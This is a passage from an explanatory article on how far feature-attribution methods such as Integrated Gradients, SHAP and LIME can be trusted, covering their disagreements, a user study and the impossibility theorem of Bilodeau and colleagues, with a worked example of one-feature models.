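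On news articles, any two methods usually gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation between the pixel scores of IG and SmoothGrad was 0.001, which is almost no relationship. The correlation was 0.90 for LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions instead of pixels. The size of the features clearly matters, although the two comparisons also used different methods. Sarpong and Commey attribute a median correlation below 0.5 to this study, but that figure doesn't appear in its text.

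In a separate survey, 25 people compared pairs of explanations of the defendants' risk scores. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the case on which the two agreed most, according to the paper's appendix. Even so, in 68% of the answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Participants often chose a method because of its reputation or because its explanation matched their intuition.

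The paper has answers from only 14 people, 12 of whom (86%) either used arbitrary rules to resolve such conflicts in their own work or didn't know how to resolve them.

### An impossibility theorem

A better benchmark wouldn't remove every difficulty. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that attributions from methods such as IG and SHAP can't by themselves reveal how a model behaves near the input. A model with one feature is enough to show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, so that completeness forces the attribution to be f(1) − f(0). Each of these models is made of two straight pieces that meet at 0.8:

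| Model | Slope below 0.8 | Slope above 0.8 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | Score rises |
| B | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | Score falls |
| C | 1.25 | 0 | 1 | No change |
| D | −1.25 | 5 | 0 | Score rises steeply |

Someone who sees only an attribution of 1 can't tell whether the feature should go up or down, or whether changing it slightly does anything. An attribution of 0 doesn't mean the model ignores the feature either.

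The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. This form requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The baseline, or at least part of a baseline distribution, lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size usually are.

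Now take any rule that uses a feature's attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. Let its sensitivity and specificity be its worst-case chances of recognising each kind. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gives 0.5 for both and does just as well. The proof constructs pairs of models like A and B that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution.

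This rules out some common uses of attributions unless the user knows more about the model. A loan applicant can't safely conclude from a positive attribution for income that earning more would improve their score, and a hospital can't safely conclude from a zero attribution for a watermark on an X-ray that the network ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

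The theorem limits the conclusions that a user can draw from the attributions, but it doesn't show that the attributions are wrong. All four in the table correctly give the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but IG satisfies both properties that the theorem assumes.

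A worst-case result might matter little if trained networks were usually simpler than models B and D. Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions on trained networks, using ten networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted which way the output would change, or whether the change would be unusually large. IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments.

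IG generally did better with a baseline of each feature's minimum value than with a baseline of zeros, though both were often close to chance. A user could not have told from the attributions which baseline to choose. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

The gradient still correctly describes sufficiently small changes wherever it exists, and in a linear model most attribution methods recover the behaviour exactly. For larger changes, the user can run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of ten watermark pixels and a network whose output can't change faster than a known rate. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with a probability of over 90% and no false alarms, whether changing the pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. This takes far more computation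 than a heatmap, but it tests the model's behaviour directly and needs no baseline.
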